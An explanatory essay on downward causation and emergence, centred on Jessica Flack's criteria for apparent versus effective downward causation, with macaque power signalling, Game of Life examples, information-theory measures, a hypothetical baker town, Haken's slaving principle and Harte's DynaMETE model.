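# Apparent and effective downward causation in collective systems: the criteria and how they are tested

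## What are weak emergence, strong emergence and downward causation?

Downward causation is the idea that a property of a whole can change the behaviour of its parts. It belongs to a larger debate about emergence, which is about how a whole can depend on its parts and still have properties or effects of its own. People debate this in fields from the philosophy of mind to biology and economics, and they often use the same words for different things.

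Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, uses macaques as a main example. A macaque that keeps losing fights to the same opponent eventually starts to give that opponent a subordination signal. It does so in peaceful moments, so the signal concerns the relationship and not just the latest fight. Within a pair, the signal nearly always goes one way. Flack defines an individual's power as the degree of consensus in the group that this individual can win fights, and the network of signals encodes that consensus. Monkeys appear to keep rough track of how many signals they receive and from whom, and the few most powerful can step into other animals' fights because nobody challenges them. So the animals jointly produce a distribution of power and then adjust their behaviour to it.

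Each monkey is a component, or interacting part, of the group. The distribution of power is an aggregate property, meaning that it belongs to the whole group and one can compute it only from the behaviour of many components. Components and aggregates sit at different levels, which philosophers often call micro and macro. These labels are relative. The philosopher Bedau (2002) points out in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that a cell is macro compared with its molecules and micro compared with the organism.

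Coarse-graining turns a micro description into a simpler macro one by summing or averaging over the details. Temperature, for example, reflects the average motion of the molecules in a gas, and for a gas in equilibrium it predicts what the gas will do next better than the speed of any single molecule does. Physicists coarse-grain a gas from outside, but the macaques coarse-grain their own interactions, which Flack calls endogenous coarse-graining. They do this in two steps. A signal condenses a history of fights into a single judgement about one opponent, and an animal's power condenses the signals of the whole group. When a component adjusts its behaviour to its own estimate of an aggregate property, Flack calls this tuning and counts it as downward causation. The downward causation is "apparent" if only some components tune, and do so imprecisely. It is "effective" if nearly all of them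 tune to a stable and predictive aggregate and largely agree in their estimates of it.

### Where the term comes from

The idea is about half a century older than Flack's version. The psychobiologist Roger Sperry put it forward in the mid-1960s with the example of a wheel rolling downhill, which Information Philosopher's *Downward Causation* dates to 1965. The atoms in the rim go round and down because the wheel does. Sperry also used the example of an eddy, which carries its water molecules along in the same way. He later added the condition that the higher-level phenomena "do not disrupt or intervene in the causal relations" among the components, which Hodgson quotes in *Downward Causation* and names "Sperry's Rule". An atom in the rim, for example, still obeys the same laws it would obey elsewhere.

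Hodgson credits Sperry with the term "downward causation" as well as the idea. El-Hani and Queiroz (2005), in *Downward Determination*, follow the more common attribution, to a 1974 essay on evolution by the psychologist Donald Campbell. Campbell asked why the jaws of worker termites and ants suit their work so well, an example that Counterbalance retells. Genes direct the making of the proteins that make up the jaw, which is correct but doesn't explain why the termite carries those genes and not others. The explanation is at a higher level of organisation, where natural selection kept the lineages whose jaws worked. In Campbell's words, quoted in Tabaczek's *The Metaphysics of Downward Causation*, the laws of the higher-level system "determine in part the distribution of lower-level events and substances". Selection affects which proteins are present, though the proteins still obey the laws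 of chemistry.

The macaques estimate their aggregate and act on the estimate, whereas neither Sperry's example nor Campbell's involves tuning. An atom in a wheel does not estimate the wheel's motion, and the proteins in a termite's jaw do not respond to selection during the termite's life. The macaques' case is easier to study because researchers can examine what each animal perceives and does next. The macaques' perception also gives Flack a reply to the objection that a mere pattern cannot be a cause: the components that perceive the pattern are "doing the work".

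In all of these cases, the arrangement of the parts fixes the whole, so it is unclear what the whole itself could cause. Two macaque groups alike in every animal and every interaction, for example, would have the same distribution of power. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, whom Bedau quotes, found "an air of paradox" in the idea that a whole alters the very conditions from which it arises. The idea does look circular when applied to a single instant, because the distribution of power would have to change the behaviour that determines it. El-Hani and Queiroz set out Kim's contrast between this same-time version and one that unfolds over time, which avoids the circularity. This month's distribution can affect next month's fights without changing the fights that produced it. But the delay does not remove Kim's "exclusion" worry, that the state of all the animals this month is already enough to bring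 about next month's fights.

### Weak and strong emergence

In weak emergence, the parts of a system fix the whole, and the whole is independent of them in the sense that it takes work to derive it from them. Bedau introduced the notion in 1997 and developed it in the 2002 paper. A property of a system is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from all the micro facts, but only by simulation. The micro facts are the rules that the components follow, the state and location of every component, and anything that enters from outside or happens by chance. Simulation means working through every component's changes of state, step by step, until the property appears. If there is a shortcut, such as a formula that gives the outcome directly, the property is not weakly emergent.

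Bedau illustrates weak emergence with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. A living cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, spreads and throws off debris for 1,103 steps, then settles into still and blinking shapes that fit in a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau holds that the only way to find out whether the pattern grows forever is to run it, so the end of its growth is a weakly emergent property.

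Under a simpler rule, by contrast, a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. A single living cell then becomes a square that gains one cell on every side at each step, so after n steps it holds (2n + 1)² living cells. We can therefore calculate that it holds 4,870,849 after 1,103 steps without running a simulation.

Weak emergence in this sense depends on whether a shortcut exists, not on whether anyone has found one, so a claim of weak emergence can turn out to be wrong if someone later finds a shortcut. Bedau imagines a calculator vastly faster than any human, and even that machine would have to go through the steps.

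Weakly emergent patterns can also affect single components. A "glider gun" in the Game of Life is a cluster of cells that emits a small travelling pattern every 46 steps. A cell in the pattern's path repeatedly comes alive when the pattern arrives, stays alive for four steps and then stays dead for 42. Bedau calls this downward causation, of the same ordinary kind as a traffic jam slowing a car. Every step follows from the rules for single cells.

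In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. The R pentomino is not strongly emergent, because running the rules is itself a deduction, however long. The usual candidate is conscious experience. On the strong view, someone who knew the state of every neuron in a person's brain and every law that governs neurons might predict a wince but could not deduce that the pain feels like anything.

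Bedau defines strong emergence somewhat differently, by irreducible causal powers, meaning that the whole has effects that no combination of the parts' powers accounts for. The two definitions aren't equivalent, because a property that nobody could deduce might still have no effects. Bedau allowed in 2002 that consciousness might be strongly emergent, but found no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science.

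### Other uses of "weak" and "strong"

Many authors distinguish weak from strong emergence, but they define the terms differently. Chalmers, as quoted by Closer To Truth, calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when truths about it are "unexpected" given the principles of the lower level. His test is therefore surprise, whereas Bedau's is the absence of a shortcut. Tabaczek attributes weak emergence to the limits of human analysis, which may vanish as knowledge grows, a reading that Bedau explicitly rejects. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, distinguishes the two by whether they are compatible with physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical. In her account, only Weak emergence is compatible with it.

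Flack calls downward causation "weak" or "strong" depending on how many components tune to the aggregate and how well they do so. The terms don't concern deduction or physicalism. A macaque group could pass from the weak form to the strong one as its members came to agree about who is powerful, and an observer could still deduce its behaviour from the individual animals just as well as before.

Emmeche, Køppe and Stjernfelt (2000), in *Levels, Emergence, and Three Versions of Downward Causation*, use a different scale, which sorts downward causation into three grades by the kind of influence the whole has. In the strong grade, the higher level acts on the lower much as one billiard ball acts on another, and changes the laws that hold there. They reject this grade because they think it conflicts with science. A cell, for instance, consists of molecules and their reactions, so it is not a separate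 thing that could act on ordinary molecules from above and turn them into biological ones.

In the medium grade, the higher level supplies constraining conditions. The parts' own laws permit several states, and the existing state of the whole limits which of these the parts can settle into. Emmeche and colleagues give the example of thoughts constraining the states of a nervous system. In the weak grade, the higher level is only the form that the parts fall into. They compare it to an attractor, a state or set of states that a system moves towards and then stays in. They consider the weak grade physically acceptable, but doubt that it gives a workable description of how a mind relates to a brain, or a cell to its molecules.

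El-Hani and Queiroz value the scheme but find its borders unclear, especially the one between strong and medium, since both can treat the higher level as a substantial thing in its own right. The border between medium and weak is also unclear. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Downward Causation* gives the example of a snow crystal. The properties of water molecules determine the crystal's sixfold symmetry but not its exact shape, and once a shape has formed, it limits where the molecules can sit. This constraint suggests the medium grade, but the shape is also an attractor, which suggests the weak one.

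Wherever one draws these borders, neither of Flack's two forms of downward causation, apparent or effective, counts as strong. When a monkey gives way to a powerful neighbour, its behaviour is consistent with the laws of physiology, however accurately it has judged the neighbour's power.

### Entropy and mutual information

Flack's effective form includes a quantitative condition, a rise in the mutual information between the levels. Mutual information builds on entropy, which in information theory measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), the entropy is

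H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values. The base-2 logarithm gives the result in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a two-headed coin has none.

The mutual information of X and Y is the drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

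Here H(X|Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. If Ann tosses a fair coin out of sight and Ben reports how it fell, but is wrong at random one time in ten, the uncertainty about the toss is 1 bit before the report and 0.47 bits after it. The toss and the report therefore share 0.53 bits. They would share 1 bit if Ben were always right, and none if he made up the report without looking.

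Two variables sometimes share information only because both depend on a third. Conditional mutual information measures what they still share once one knows the third variable, Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

If Cara reports the same toss and, like Ben, makes independent errors one time in ten, her reports agree with his 82 per cent of the time, and the two share 0.32 bits of information. But someone who already knows how the coin fell learns nothing more about Ben's report from Cara's, so the conditional mutual information is 0. Conditioning can also increase mutual information. Two separate fair coins share no information, but someone who knows whether they matched can work out one from the other, so their conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

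For collectives, Flack uses the conditional mutual information I(S;M|E), where S is the aggregate property, M is the behaviour of the components and E is the state of the environment or some other underlying constraint. In the macaques, E can be fighting ability. If ability fully determined both the signals and the distribution of power, the value would be 0. A value above 0 means that the signals and the distribution share information that ability does not account for. It does not show the direction of influence, because mutual information is symmetric, with or without conditioning on a third variable. The value could be high because the monkeys' behaviour shapes the distribution of power, or because the distribution shapes their behaviour.

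## What makes downward causation effective rather than apparent?

### From feedback to tuning

In the terms that Flack proposed in 2017, downward causation occurs when components estimate an aggregate property and tune their behaviour to the estimate. A deer would do this if it judged its herd too big and left. If the components are affected by the property without having to estimate it, the effect is simple feedback. For example, when a herd grows, it eats down the grass, and the hungrier deer have fewer fawns, even if no deer knows how big the herd is.

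An estimate in this sense need not be conscious. Flack allows for systems that pick up regularities over evolutionary time as well as by learning, so in principle a component could be a cell. Some animals probably do more than that, since *Rethinking animal social complexity measures with the help of complex systems concepts* (2018) describes them as sometimes explicitly recognising properties of their society and using them, for example in decisions about fighting and cooperating.

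To tune to an aggregate, components have to do some coarse-graining themselves. They make mistakes and have limited data and memory, so this endogenous coarse-graining is less faithful than a physicist's coarse-graining of a gas, which loses detail but adds nothing from outside. It still helps them by reducing what they have to remember and by smoothing out noise. Once a macaque has signalled to an opponent, it could in principle forget the fights that led up to the signal, though Flack notes that nobody yet knows exactly how this works. A single fight can go either way for passing reasons, so a summary of many fights is a better guide to the next one.

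Endogenous coarse-graining doesn't always lead to downward causation. The biologist Walter Fontana and co-workers describe "fragments", patterns of interaction between proteins that a cell's signalling system recognises and uses as units. Flack counts this as endogenous coarse-graining but leaves open whether it is relevant to downward causation. The macaques produce their aggregate together, whereas the work on fragments does not explain how the molecules produce the fragments.

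Flack holds that tuning also requires the aggregate to change slowly compared with both the behaviour that produces it and the process of estimating it. Otherwise the estimate would be out of date before a component could use it.

### The apparent form

Apparent downward causation requires only a few components to tune their behavior to their estimates, and in the macaque example Flack requires just one. That component's estimate can be wrong, predict the future poorly, or lead to a bad strategy, and other components can have quite different estimates. Flack keeps the requirements this weak so that researchers can study how downward causation gets stronger or weaker as a system changes, and how that affects the system's performance.

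Flack (2012), in *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems*, held that an aggregate can feed back on individuals only if they can make reasonable estimates of it from the behaviour they see. The 2017 version drops this requirement, but some connection between estimate and aggregate has to remain. If a monkey formed its picture of the group's power structure at random, a change in the real structure would not affect its behaviour, and it would be hard to call the picture an estimate of power. Flack does not specify how strong the connection has to be.

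In both apparent and effective downward causation, the components cause the behaviour. The two forms differ in how widely and consistently the components track the aggregate, and in how good a guide it is. The word "apparent" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that only the weak form is an illusion. In a 2014 essay, which appears in Krakauer's *Worlds Hidden in Plain Sight*, Flack wrote of "the appearance of downward causation" when estimates agree and the aggregate has settled, which is close to what the 2017 paper calls effective. The Santa Fe Institute, where Flack works, explained the effective form similarly in *New paper answers causation conundrum* (2017), saying that the higher level seems to cause the behaviour while the components are in fact using coarse-grained variables to guide their decisions.

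### The five criteria for the effective form

Flack's introduction gives five conditions under which apparent downward causation becomes effective:

1. The aggregate property predicts the future state of the system.
2. The aggregate property is robust to small perturbations.
3. Nearly all components use estimates of the aggregate to tune their decisions.
4. The components largely agree in their estimates.
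5. As the estimates converge, mutual information between the components' behaviour and the aggregate rises.

The prediction criterion rules out aggregates that components respond to but that don't help them predict anything. If people choose whichever restaurant was fullest last night, but last night's crowd has no relation to tonight's, they are tuning to an aggregate that doesn't help them. In Flack's list, the aggregate has to predict the future state of the system. *An Investigation into the Causal Mechanism of Political Opinion Dynamics* (Widler, Kamińska and colleagues, 2025) restates the criterion as predicting the future state of the lower-level components. The temperature of a gas would meet only the first version, because it predicts what the gas will do but not where any one molecule will go.

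Robustness rules out aggregates that one component's lapse can overturn. If a committee of nine splits five to four, the majority may last for months and predict every vote in that time, but one member could reverse it by changing their mind. Flack doesn't specify how small a "small" perturbation must be, but this presumably depends on how much the components' behaviour normally varies.

The third criterion, near-universal use, excludes groups in which only a minority of members tune their behavior to the collective property. If only the few most powerful macaques used the distribution of power, the downward causation would remain apparent rather than effective, even if they judged that distribution well.

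The agreement criterion requires the members of a group to tune to the same picture of the whole, rather than each to its own. According to Flack, macaques are more likely to agree if every pair has fought, if the animals have seen similar numbers of fights, if they learn from one another, and if they are about equally good at working out who is strong. Large differences in fighting ability also help, because they make the power structure easier to learn and mistakes about it more harmful, which gives the animals a reason to get it right. Finally, downward causation can reinforce itself, since animals that tune to the same structure make that structure easier to see. Even under these conditions, a group can agree on a wrong estimate.

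It is less obvious what the fifth criterion rules out. If nearly all components tune to the aggregate and agree about it, their behaviour would probably carry more information about it than before. Flack's wording, that there "should be an increase", could equally be a prediction or a requirement. The criterion may be most useful as a check, because researchers can record behaviour and compute aggregates but cannot observe an animal's estimates. It also concerns a change in mutual information rather than its level, so a researcher who arrived long after a group's members came to agree might find mutual information high and steady, with no increase.

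Parts of the list are older than the 2017 paper. In *Timescales, Symmetry, and Uncertainty Reduction in the Origins of Hierarchy*, Flack, Erwin and colleagues named four properties that power must have. Others must perceive an animal as able to use force, the group must share that perception, and the perception must be stable over time. Each animal must also be able to estimate its relative power well enough that the estimate correlates with its real fighting ability. The second and third properties reappear in the five criteria as agreement and as a slow, predictive aggregate. The five criteria omit the link to real ability, though Flack returns to accuracy at the end of the 2017 paper.

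### A group of ten

In a hypothetical town, ten bakers each set the price of a loaf every morning. The aggregate property is the average price over all ten shops and the past 30 days, which is £3.00. It is robust because it combines 300 prices, so if one baker charges £1 more for a single day, the average rises by only a third of a penny. It is also predictive because costs in the town change slowly, which makes last month's average a better guide to next week's prices than one shop's price on one day. At first no baker pays attention to the average, so there is no downward causation.

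Then one baker starts to set her price by her estimate of the average. She knows only two shops, both cheap, and guesses £2.40. Her guess is wrong, but it is somewhat connected to the average, because it would go up if prices rose across the town. This is apparent downward causation. The average still meets the criteria of prediction and robustness, but nine of the ten bakers don't use it, so the criterion of near-universal use is not met. There are also no other estimates yet for hers to agree or converge with.

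Next, all ten bakers tune. Each watches a few nearby shops, and their guesses at the average price run from £2.20 to £3.80. Their errors happen to cancel out and the guesses average £3.00, so the real average hardly moves and remains a good guide. Prediction, robustness and universal use now all hold, but the downward causation is still only apparent because the bakers' estimates differ widely and aren't converging. If each baker had mostly noticed the cheapest rival, they would all have cut their prices, and last month's average would have been a poor guide to next month's.

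Finally, the bakers start posting their prices in a shared list, and their guesses narrow to between £2.95 and £3.05. The agreement criterion now holds. Suppose two bakers raise their prices by £1 and keep them there. Over the next month the average rises by 20p, and the other eight see this and begin to follow. Before the list, only those who happened to watch one of the two shops would have reacted. Any one baker's price should now be easier to predict from the average than it used to be, as the mutual information criterion requires. Someone would have to measure this improvement to confirm it. If it is confirmed, all five criteria hold and the downward causation is effective.

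### Environment, behaviour and aggregate

Flack diagrams the relations between the levels using three variables and three algorithms that link them. The variables are the environment E, the components' behaviour M and the aggregate S, as in I(S;M|E). The algorithm P turns the environment into behaviour, and C, the collective computation, combines that behaviour into the aggregate. D is the downward algorithm, by which the components estimate S and use the estimate to tune their behaviour.

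For the bakers, E includes the cost of flour, M is the set of prices they charge and S is the 30-day average. P is the way each baker turns costs into a price, and C is the averaging. D is the step in which a baker estimates the average and adjusts her own price. Before any baker tuned her price to the average, the town had all of these except D. The criteria of prediction and robustness concern S, those of near-universal use and agreement concern D, and the fifth concerns the relation between S and M.

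The environment can also make S and M move together without any tuning. If flour doubles in price, all ten bakers may charge more and the average will rise, even if none of them looks at another shop's prices. Flack therefore conditions on E. If I(S;M|E) increases over time, she takes it as a sign that a new level of organisation is forming.

The diagram also allows for aggregates that depend little on the environment. Flack gives the example of a stock price, which is loosely connected to the firm's value but also depends on how traders respond to one another. The macaques' power structure also reflects both fighting ability and the animals' collective judgement. Where the environment contributes little, Flack describes the components as "constructing their macroscopic worlds". She expects this to be common wherever information processing is important.

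D combines two steps, estimating the aggregate and responding to it, and the agreement criterion applies only to the estimating. Two bakers can agree that the average price is £3.00 but set different prices. One has a shop by the station and charges 20p more than the average, while the other has a cheap oven and charges 10p less. Each price still follows the average up and down, so the difference does not prevent mutual information from rising. Among the macaques, likewise, a weak animal and a powerful one may agree about who is powerful, but the weak one gives way, while the powerful one can break up a fight at little risk.

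Flack gives two reasons why responses may continue to differ. Components have different resources, so a strategy that is easy for one to carry out may be hard for another. Too much uniformity would also put the group at risk by moving the system towards a critical point, where a small disturbance can have large effects. This shifts the emphasis from the 2014 essay, in which Flack valued agreement partly because it made it more likely that everyone was "tuning the same way". Widler and colleagues are closer to the older view, describing the effective form as leading to "perfect tuning and convergence", a phrase that hardly allows for components that share an estimate but respond to it differently.

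### When is there a new level of organisation?

Flack connects effective downward causation with the origin of new levels of organisation, such as a society with a settled power structure. In her introduction, she proposes that one can start to speak of a new level once the five criteria hold. Her conclusion has a different list of five, and her macaque example has a third version. The table compares all three.

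| | Effective form (introduction) | Macaque example | New level (conclusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Aggregate predicts the future state of the system | Power distribution predicts the cost of social interaction | Aggregate is sufficient to predict the system's dynamics at the macroscopic scale |
| Robustness | Aggregate is robust to small perturbations | Power distribution is robust to small perturbations in signalling, and slower than both fights and signals | Not on the list |
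| Use | Nearly all components tune to their estimates | Not on the list | Components rely more on the aggregate than on microscopic behaviour |
| Agreement | Components largely agree | Estimates begin to converge | Components largely agree |
| Mutual information | Rises between behaviour and aggregate | Is high between power distribution and fighting ability | Exists between the new level and the behaviour one level down |
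| Accuracy | Not on the list | Not a separate item | Estimates are good approximations of the ideal value |

The conclusion adds two requirements. The first is that components rely more on the coarse-grained description than on microscopic behaviour. A baker who glances at the town's average price but mostly copies this morning's price next door would meet the introduction's use criterion but fail this one. The 2014 essay already included this requirement, and its test for a new level consisted only of greater reliance on the aggregate and broad agreement about it.

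The second is accuracy. Flack compares the components' estimates with the value an observer with perfect information would compute, and requires them to be close enough to be useful for prediction. She presents this as a requirement "in addition to downward causation", so meeting the criteria for effective downward causation would no longer be enough for a new level. That contradicts the introduction, unless the introduction is meant as a rough first statement.

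Accuracy is difficult to judge when the estimates themselves change the aggregate. Suppose a trade newsletter misprints the bakers' average of £3.00 as £3.50, and all ten believe it and charge £3.50. On the first day their estimate is off by 50p. After 30 days the average really is £3.50, so the estimate is exactly right, but only because the bakers acted on it. If costs in the town justify only £3.00, the new price still has no basis in the environment. Flack's ideal observer has perfect information about regularities "in the system or environment", and here the two give different answers, because the bakers' estimate matches the prices but not the costs. Flack expects a group to fail eventually if the aggregate it relies on doesn't capture the underlying regularities, though this may take a long time.

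The fifth row of the table is the least consistent. In the introduction, the criterion is a rise in the mutual information between behaviour and the aggregate. For the macaques, Flack instead requires high mutual information between the distribution of power and fighting ability. In the diagram, this relates S to E and not to M, so it is closer to a test of accuracy. In the conclusion, the criterion is only that there is some mutual information between the levels. A group could easily pass one of these tests and fail another.

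### What the criteria leave open

Flack does not quantify "nearly universally" or "largely agree". The use criterion presumably holds if nine of the ten bakers tune and fails if only two do, but the paper gives no way to decide the case of six. Widler and colleagues remove part of the vagueness by requiring that all components tune to the same aggregate properties. This requirement is much harder to satisfy, because a single inattentive member would disqualify a group of any size. For accuracy, Flack acknowledges the gap, saying that what counts as "good enough" is an open question and depends on the system.

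There is also no rule for groups that meet only some of the criteria. When all the bakers were tuning to conflicting estimates, they met three of the five. One could call the result apparent, as the section on the bakers did, on the grounds that the effective form needs all five. But Flack also writes that a system "begins to show" effective downward causation, which suggests a matter of degree. If so, we would need a way to compare a group that has strong agreement and a fragile aggregate with one that has weak agreement and a robust aggregate. Later work has not settled the list of criteria either. *Collective Computation in Animal Fission-Fusion Dynamics* (Ramos-Fernandez, Smith Aguilar and colleagues, 2020), which Flack co-wrote, describes the effective form more briefly. A social structure feeds back in this way as it consolidates and individuals start to "reference it" in their decisions.

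Whether downward causation is effective also depends on which aggregate is considered. Flack finds "simple effective downward causation" within pairs of macaques, where both animals adjust to the subordination signal. She is more cautious about the distribution of power in the whole group, and sets out what would have to be true "when/if" the effective form appears. The same animals could therefore show effective downward causation in pairs but only apparent downward causation as a group.

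Flack also declines to discuss when the proposal meets strict definitions of causality. This omission matters most for the use criterion, which is already a causal claim. A baker uses her estimate of the average to set her price only if a different estimate would have led her to charge a different price. One could test this by giving her a false figure and seeing what she charges the next day, but none of the five criteria requires such an experiment.

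## Why must the aggregate change more slowly than its parts?

### What a slow aggregate offers

In Flack's list of criteria, the one about prediction includes the bracketed note "slow variables". A slow variable is an aggregate property that changes much more slowly than the behaviour that produces it, such as the bakers' 30-day average price.

Suppose each baker's daily price varies at random around £3.00 with a standard deviation (a typical deviation) of 30p, independently of the other shops and of other days. Averaging n independent values divides the standard deviation by √n, so the average of ten prices on one day is typically within about 10p of £3.00, and the average of 300 prices over 30 days is typically within 2p. Averaging over many shops reduces noise, but it doesn't by itself make the average slow, because tomorrow's ten-shop average will use ten new prices that don't depend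 on today's. To be slow, the aggregate also needs some memory. The 30-day average has this because it shares 290 of its 300 prices with yesterday's, and it typically moves by less than half a penny a day.

In the macaques, both signaling and power have this memory. Once a monkey has started to signal to an opponent, it has to win several of their fights before it stops. An animal's power changes even more slowly, because a change in one relationship barely affects it. Flack compared how quickly fights and signals change in a captive group and found that signals change much more slowly.

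Slowness also gives components time to learn the aggregate before their estimates go out of date. Flack writes that a very slow aggregate "effectively becomes the 'social' environment". A weak monkey can't become powerful by winning one fight, so it has to act within the existing structure. The aggregate can constrain components even if it summarises their behaviour badly. Flack gives the example of social institutions that are highly constraining and very hard to change.

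Flack also expects slow aggregates to help components adapt faster. With a stable reference point, they can fine-tune what they already do and try alternatives without losing much. A baker who knows that the average price will still be about £3.00 next week can charge £3.10 on Tuesday and see how many customers she loses. If the average changed a lot from day to day, she couldn't tell whether customers had left because of her price or everyone else's.

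### The cost of too much slowness

An aggregate can also change too slowly. Flack points out that the macaques' power structure has to represent, at least roughly, their fighting abilities, which change over time. If the structure never changed, it would be perfectly stable but would gradually become useless as a guide to who would win a fight.

The bakers' average shows how the two needs conflict. Suppose that rising costs push the typical price up by r pence a day. The prices in a T-day average are (T − 1)/2 days old on average, so the average lags behind today's typical price by r(T − 1)/2 pence. For n bakers whose prices have a standard deviation of σ, the mean squared error is

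σ²/(nT) + r²(T − 1)²/4.

A longer window reduces the error from noise, σ²/(nT), but increases the error from lag. With ten bakers and a standard deviation of 30p, the best window is about 27 days if the typical price rises by 0.1p a day, but only 9 days if it rises by 0.5p a day. At the faster rate, a 30-day average would be about 7p too low. The best speed for an aggregate therefore depends on how noisy the behaviour is and how fast the underlying conditions change. Flack leaves open what the best match between power and fighting ability would be for the macaques.

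The problem gets worse when components adjust their behaviour to the aggregate. If all ten bakers charged last month's average, the average would stop changing, whatever happened to the price of flour. Flack calls this "informational lock-in". Something similar could happen to the macaques, because a pair fights less once one of them has signalled. This makes the relationship more stable, but it also gives the weaker animal fewer chances to show that it has become stronger. So the aggregate can change more slowly because the animals tune to it.

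The macaques still fight sometimes, and Flack suggests that these remaining fights let them keep learning, so that a relationship can eventually reverse. On this view, the members of a group can base their decisions on slow signals while fast-changing fights keep them up to date, so the group doesn't need a single speed that is both predictable and adaptable. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because Flack's observations cover four months in which the power structure was stable. They don't show how well the remaining fights help a group adapt when abilities change a lot.

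### Haken's slaving principle

Physicists have a well-developed theory of how slow variables govern fast ones. Hermann Haken made it central to synergetics, his general theory of self-organisation, which began with examples such as the laser. As Schmietendorf (2026) explains in *How causal is "circular causality"?*, a system starts out disordered, and some outside condition, such as the power supplied to a laser, gradually changes. At a critical point, a few patterns of collective motion, or modes, become unstable and start to grow slowly. Haken called these slow modes order parameters. The other modes are stable and adjust to the order parameters almost instantly.

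Haken combined the slaving principle with "circular causality", in which the order parameters govern the other modes but also arise from them. *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology* quotes a description of the order parameter as a puppeteer "who lets the puppets dance".

Two equations are enough to show the principle:

du/dt = λu − us

ds/dt = −γs + u².

Here u and s are the sizes of the slow and fast modes. Each without the other, u would grow at the rate λ and s would decay at the rate γ. Through the term −us, s slows the growth of u, and through the term u², u drives s. In a simple laser, u is roughly the strength of the light wave, and s is how much the light has depleted the energy stored in the atoms.

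If γ is much larger than λ, s settles down before u has changed much. We can therefore treat u as constant for a moment and set ds/dt to 0, which gives

s ≈ u²/γ.

Substituting this into the equation for u gives

du/dt ≈ λu − u³/γ.

Only one equation is left to solve, because s follows u. *On the Concept of Dynamical Reduction* (2019) describes this method, adiabatic elimination, and notes that it works best when the slow variables are close to neutral stability, so that they hardly grow or decay. In these equations, that means λ is close to 0. Wunderlin and Haken, in *Generalized Ginzburg-Landau Equations, Slaving Principle and Center Manifold Theorem*, use "slaving" and "adiabatic elimination" interchangeably. They also relate the method to the centre manifold theorem, which gives conditions under which one can write the fast variables as functions of the slow ones near a critical point.

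With λ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the slow mode stops growing when λu = u³/γ, which gives u = √(λγ) = 0.1 and s = 0.01. If s suddenly doubles to 0.02, it is almost back to 0.01 after four units of time, and u has fallen by only about 1 per cent. If u is halved instead, s drops to about a quarter of its old value within a few units, but u takes more than 100 units to climb back to 0.09. The influence still goes both ways, since u would grow forever if s didn't limit it.

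After a small disturbance near the steady state, u and s return smoothly if γ is at least eight times λ. If γ is smaller, the two speeds are too close, so s reacts too late and both variables overshoot and oscillate before they settle. The factor of eight is specific to these two equations, but late reactions can cause similar problems in a group whose members respond to an out-of-date aggregate.

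A laser shares several features with Flack's effective form of downward causation. The strength of the light is predictive and, above the critical point, robust to small disturbances. The state of the atoms also depends closely on the strength of the light, so the mutual information between the two could well rise as the laser switches on. But nothing in the laser estimates the strength of the light, just as no atom in Sperry's wheel estimates the wheel's motion. In Flack's terms this is simple feedback, so even a very large difference in speed doesn't amount to downward causation. Whether the order parameter causes anything or is just a convenient description is a separate question, and Schmietendorf sets out both readings.

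The brain, which unlike a laser can learn, is a harder case. *Self-organization of brain function* applies the slaving principle to perception. Neurons act in milliseconds, while percepts take between half a second and a few seconds to develop, at least a hundred times as long. But the difference in speed doesn't show whether any neuron adjusts to an estimate of the whole percept or just responds to the neurons connected to it.

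### When the aggregate enters the rules for the parts

The ecologist John Harte and his co-workers have studied what happens when the aggregate doesn't change slowly. They started from a theory that uses a few totals for an ecosystem, such as the number of species and of individuals, to predict other patterns, such as how many species are rare. The theory assumes that the totals change so slowly that their current values are enough to predict these patterns. Harte, Umemura and Brush (2021) point out in *DynaMETE* that the theory often fails after a disturbance. In moth counts at Rothamsted in England, for example, the less disturbed sites fit the predicted pattern, but the more disturbed ones had fewer rare species.

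DynaMETE adds the rates at which the totals are changing, along with explicit rules for births, deaths, growth and migration. Some of these rules contain the totals themselves. For a species with n individuals, each with metabolic rate ε, the rule for population change is

dn/dt = (b₀ − d₀E/E_c) n/ε^(1/3) + m₀n/N.

Here b₀ and d₀ set the birth and death rates, and m₀ is the number of immigrants arriving in the whole community. N is the total number of individuals, E is their total metabolic rate and E_c is the community's metabolic limit. Deaths therefore depend on how close the whole community's metabolic rate is to that limit.

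Harte and colleagues give values for a forest like the one on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, with 230,000 trees and E about 2 per cent above E_c. In this forest, a species with 1,000 trees, each with eight times the metabolic rate of the smallest tree counted, has about 100 births, 102 deaths and two arrivals a year, so its numbers hold steady. If the metabolism of the whole forest rose by 10 per cent, the species would have about 112 deaths a year and its numbers would start to fall, even though nothing about its own trees had changed.

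To get from single species back to the totals, the theory needs a distribution of n and ε across the community. It uses the maximum entropy distribution, the flattest one that fits the known totals and their rates of change. Averaging the rules over this distribution gives the next change in the totals. The new totals then go into the rules, and the cycle repeats.

Harte and other co-workers generalised the approach in *Dynamical theory of complex systems with two-way micro-macro causation* (2024), replacing the ecological rules with transition functions f(x, X), where x stands for the microscopic variables and X for the macroscopic ones. The macroscopic variables are averages over the microscopic ones, but they also help determine how the microscopic ones change.

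In a simple worked example, this two-way link slowed the system's recovery from disturbances. It could also turn random shocks with no pattern over time into slow drifts, which the paper calls a "reddened" spectrum. The system could also show hysteresis, meaning that changing a parameter and then changing it back did not simply undo the effect. Slow recovery and hysteresis resemble the lock-in that worried Flack, and they suggest that the link between levels can itself make a system slow, even if the aggregate was not especially slow to begin with.

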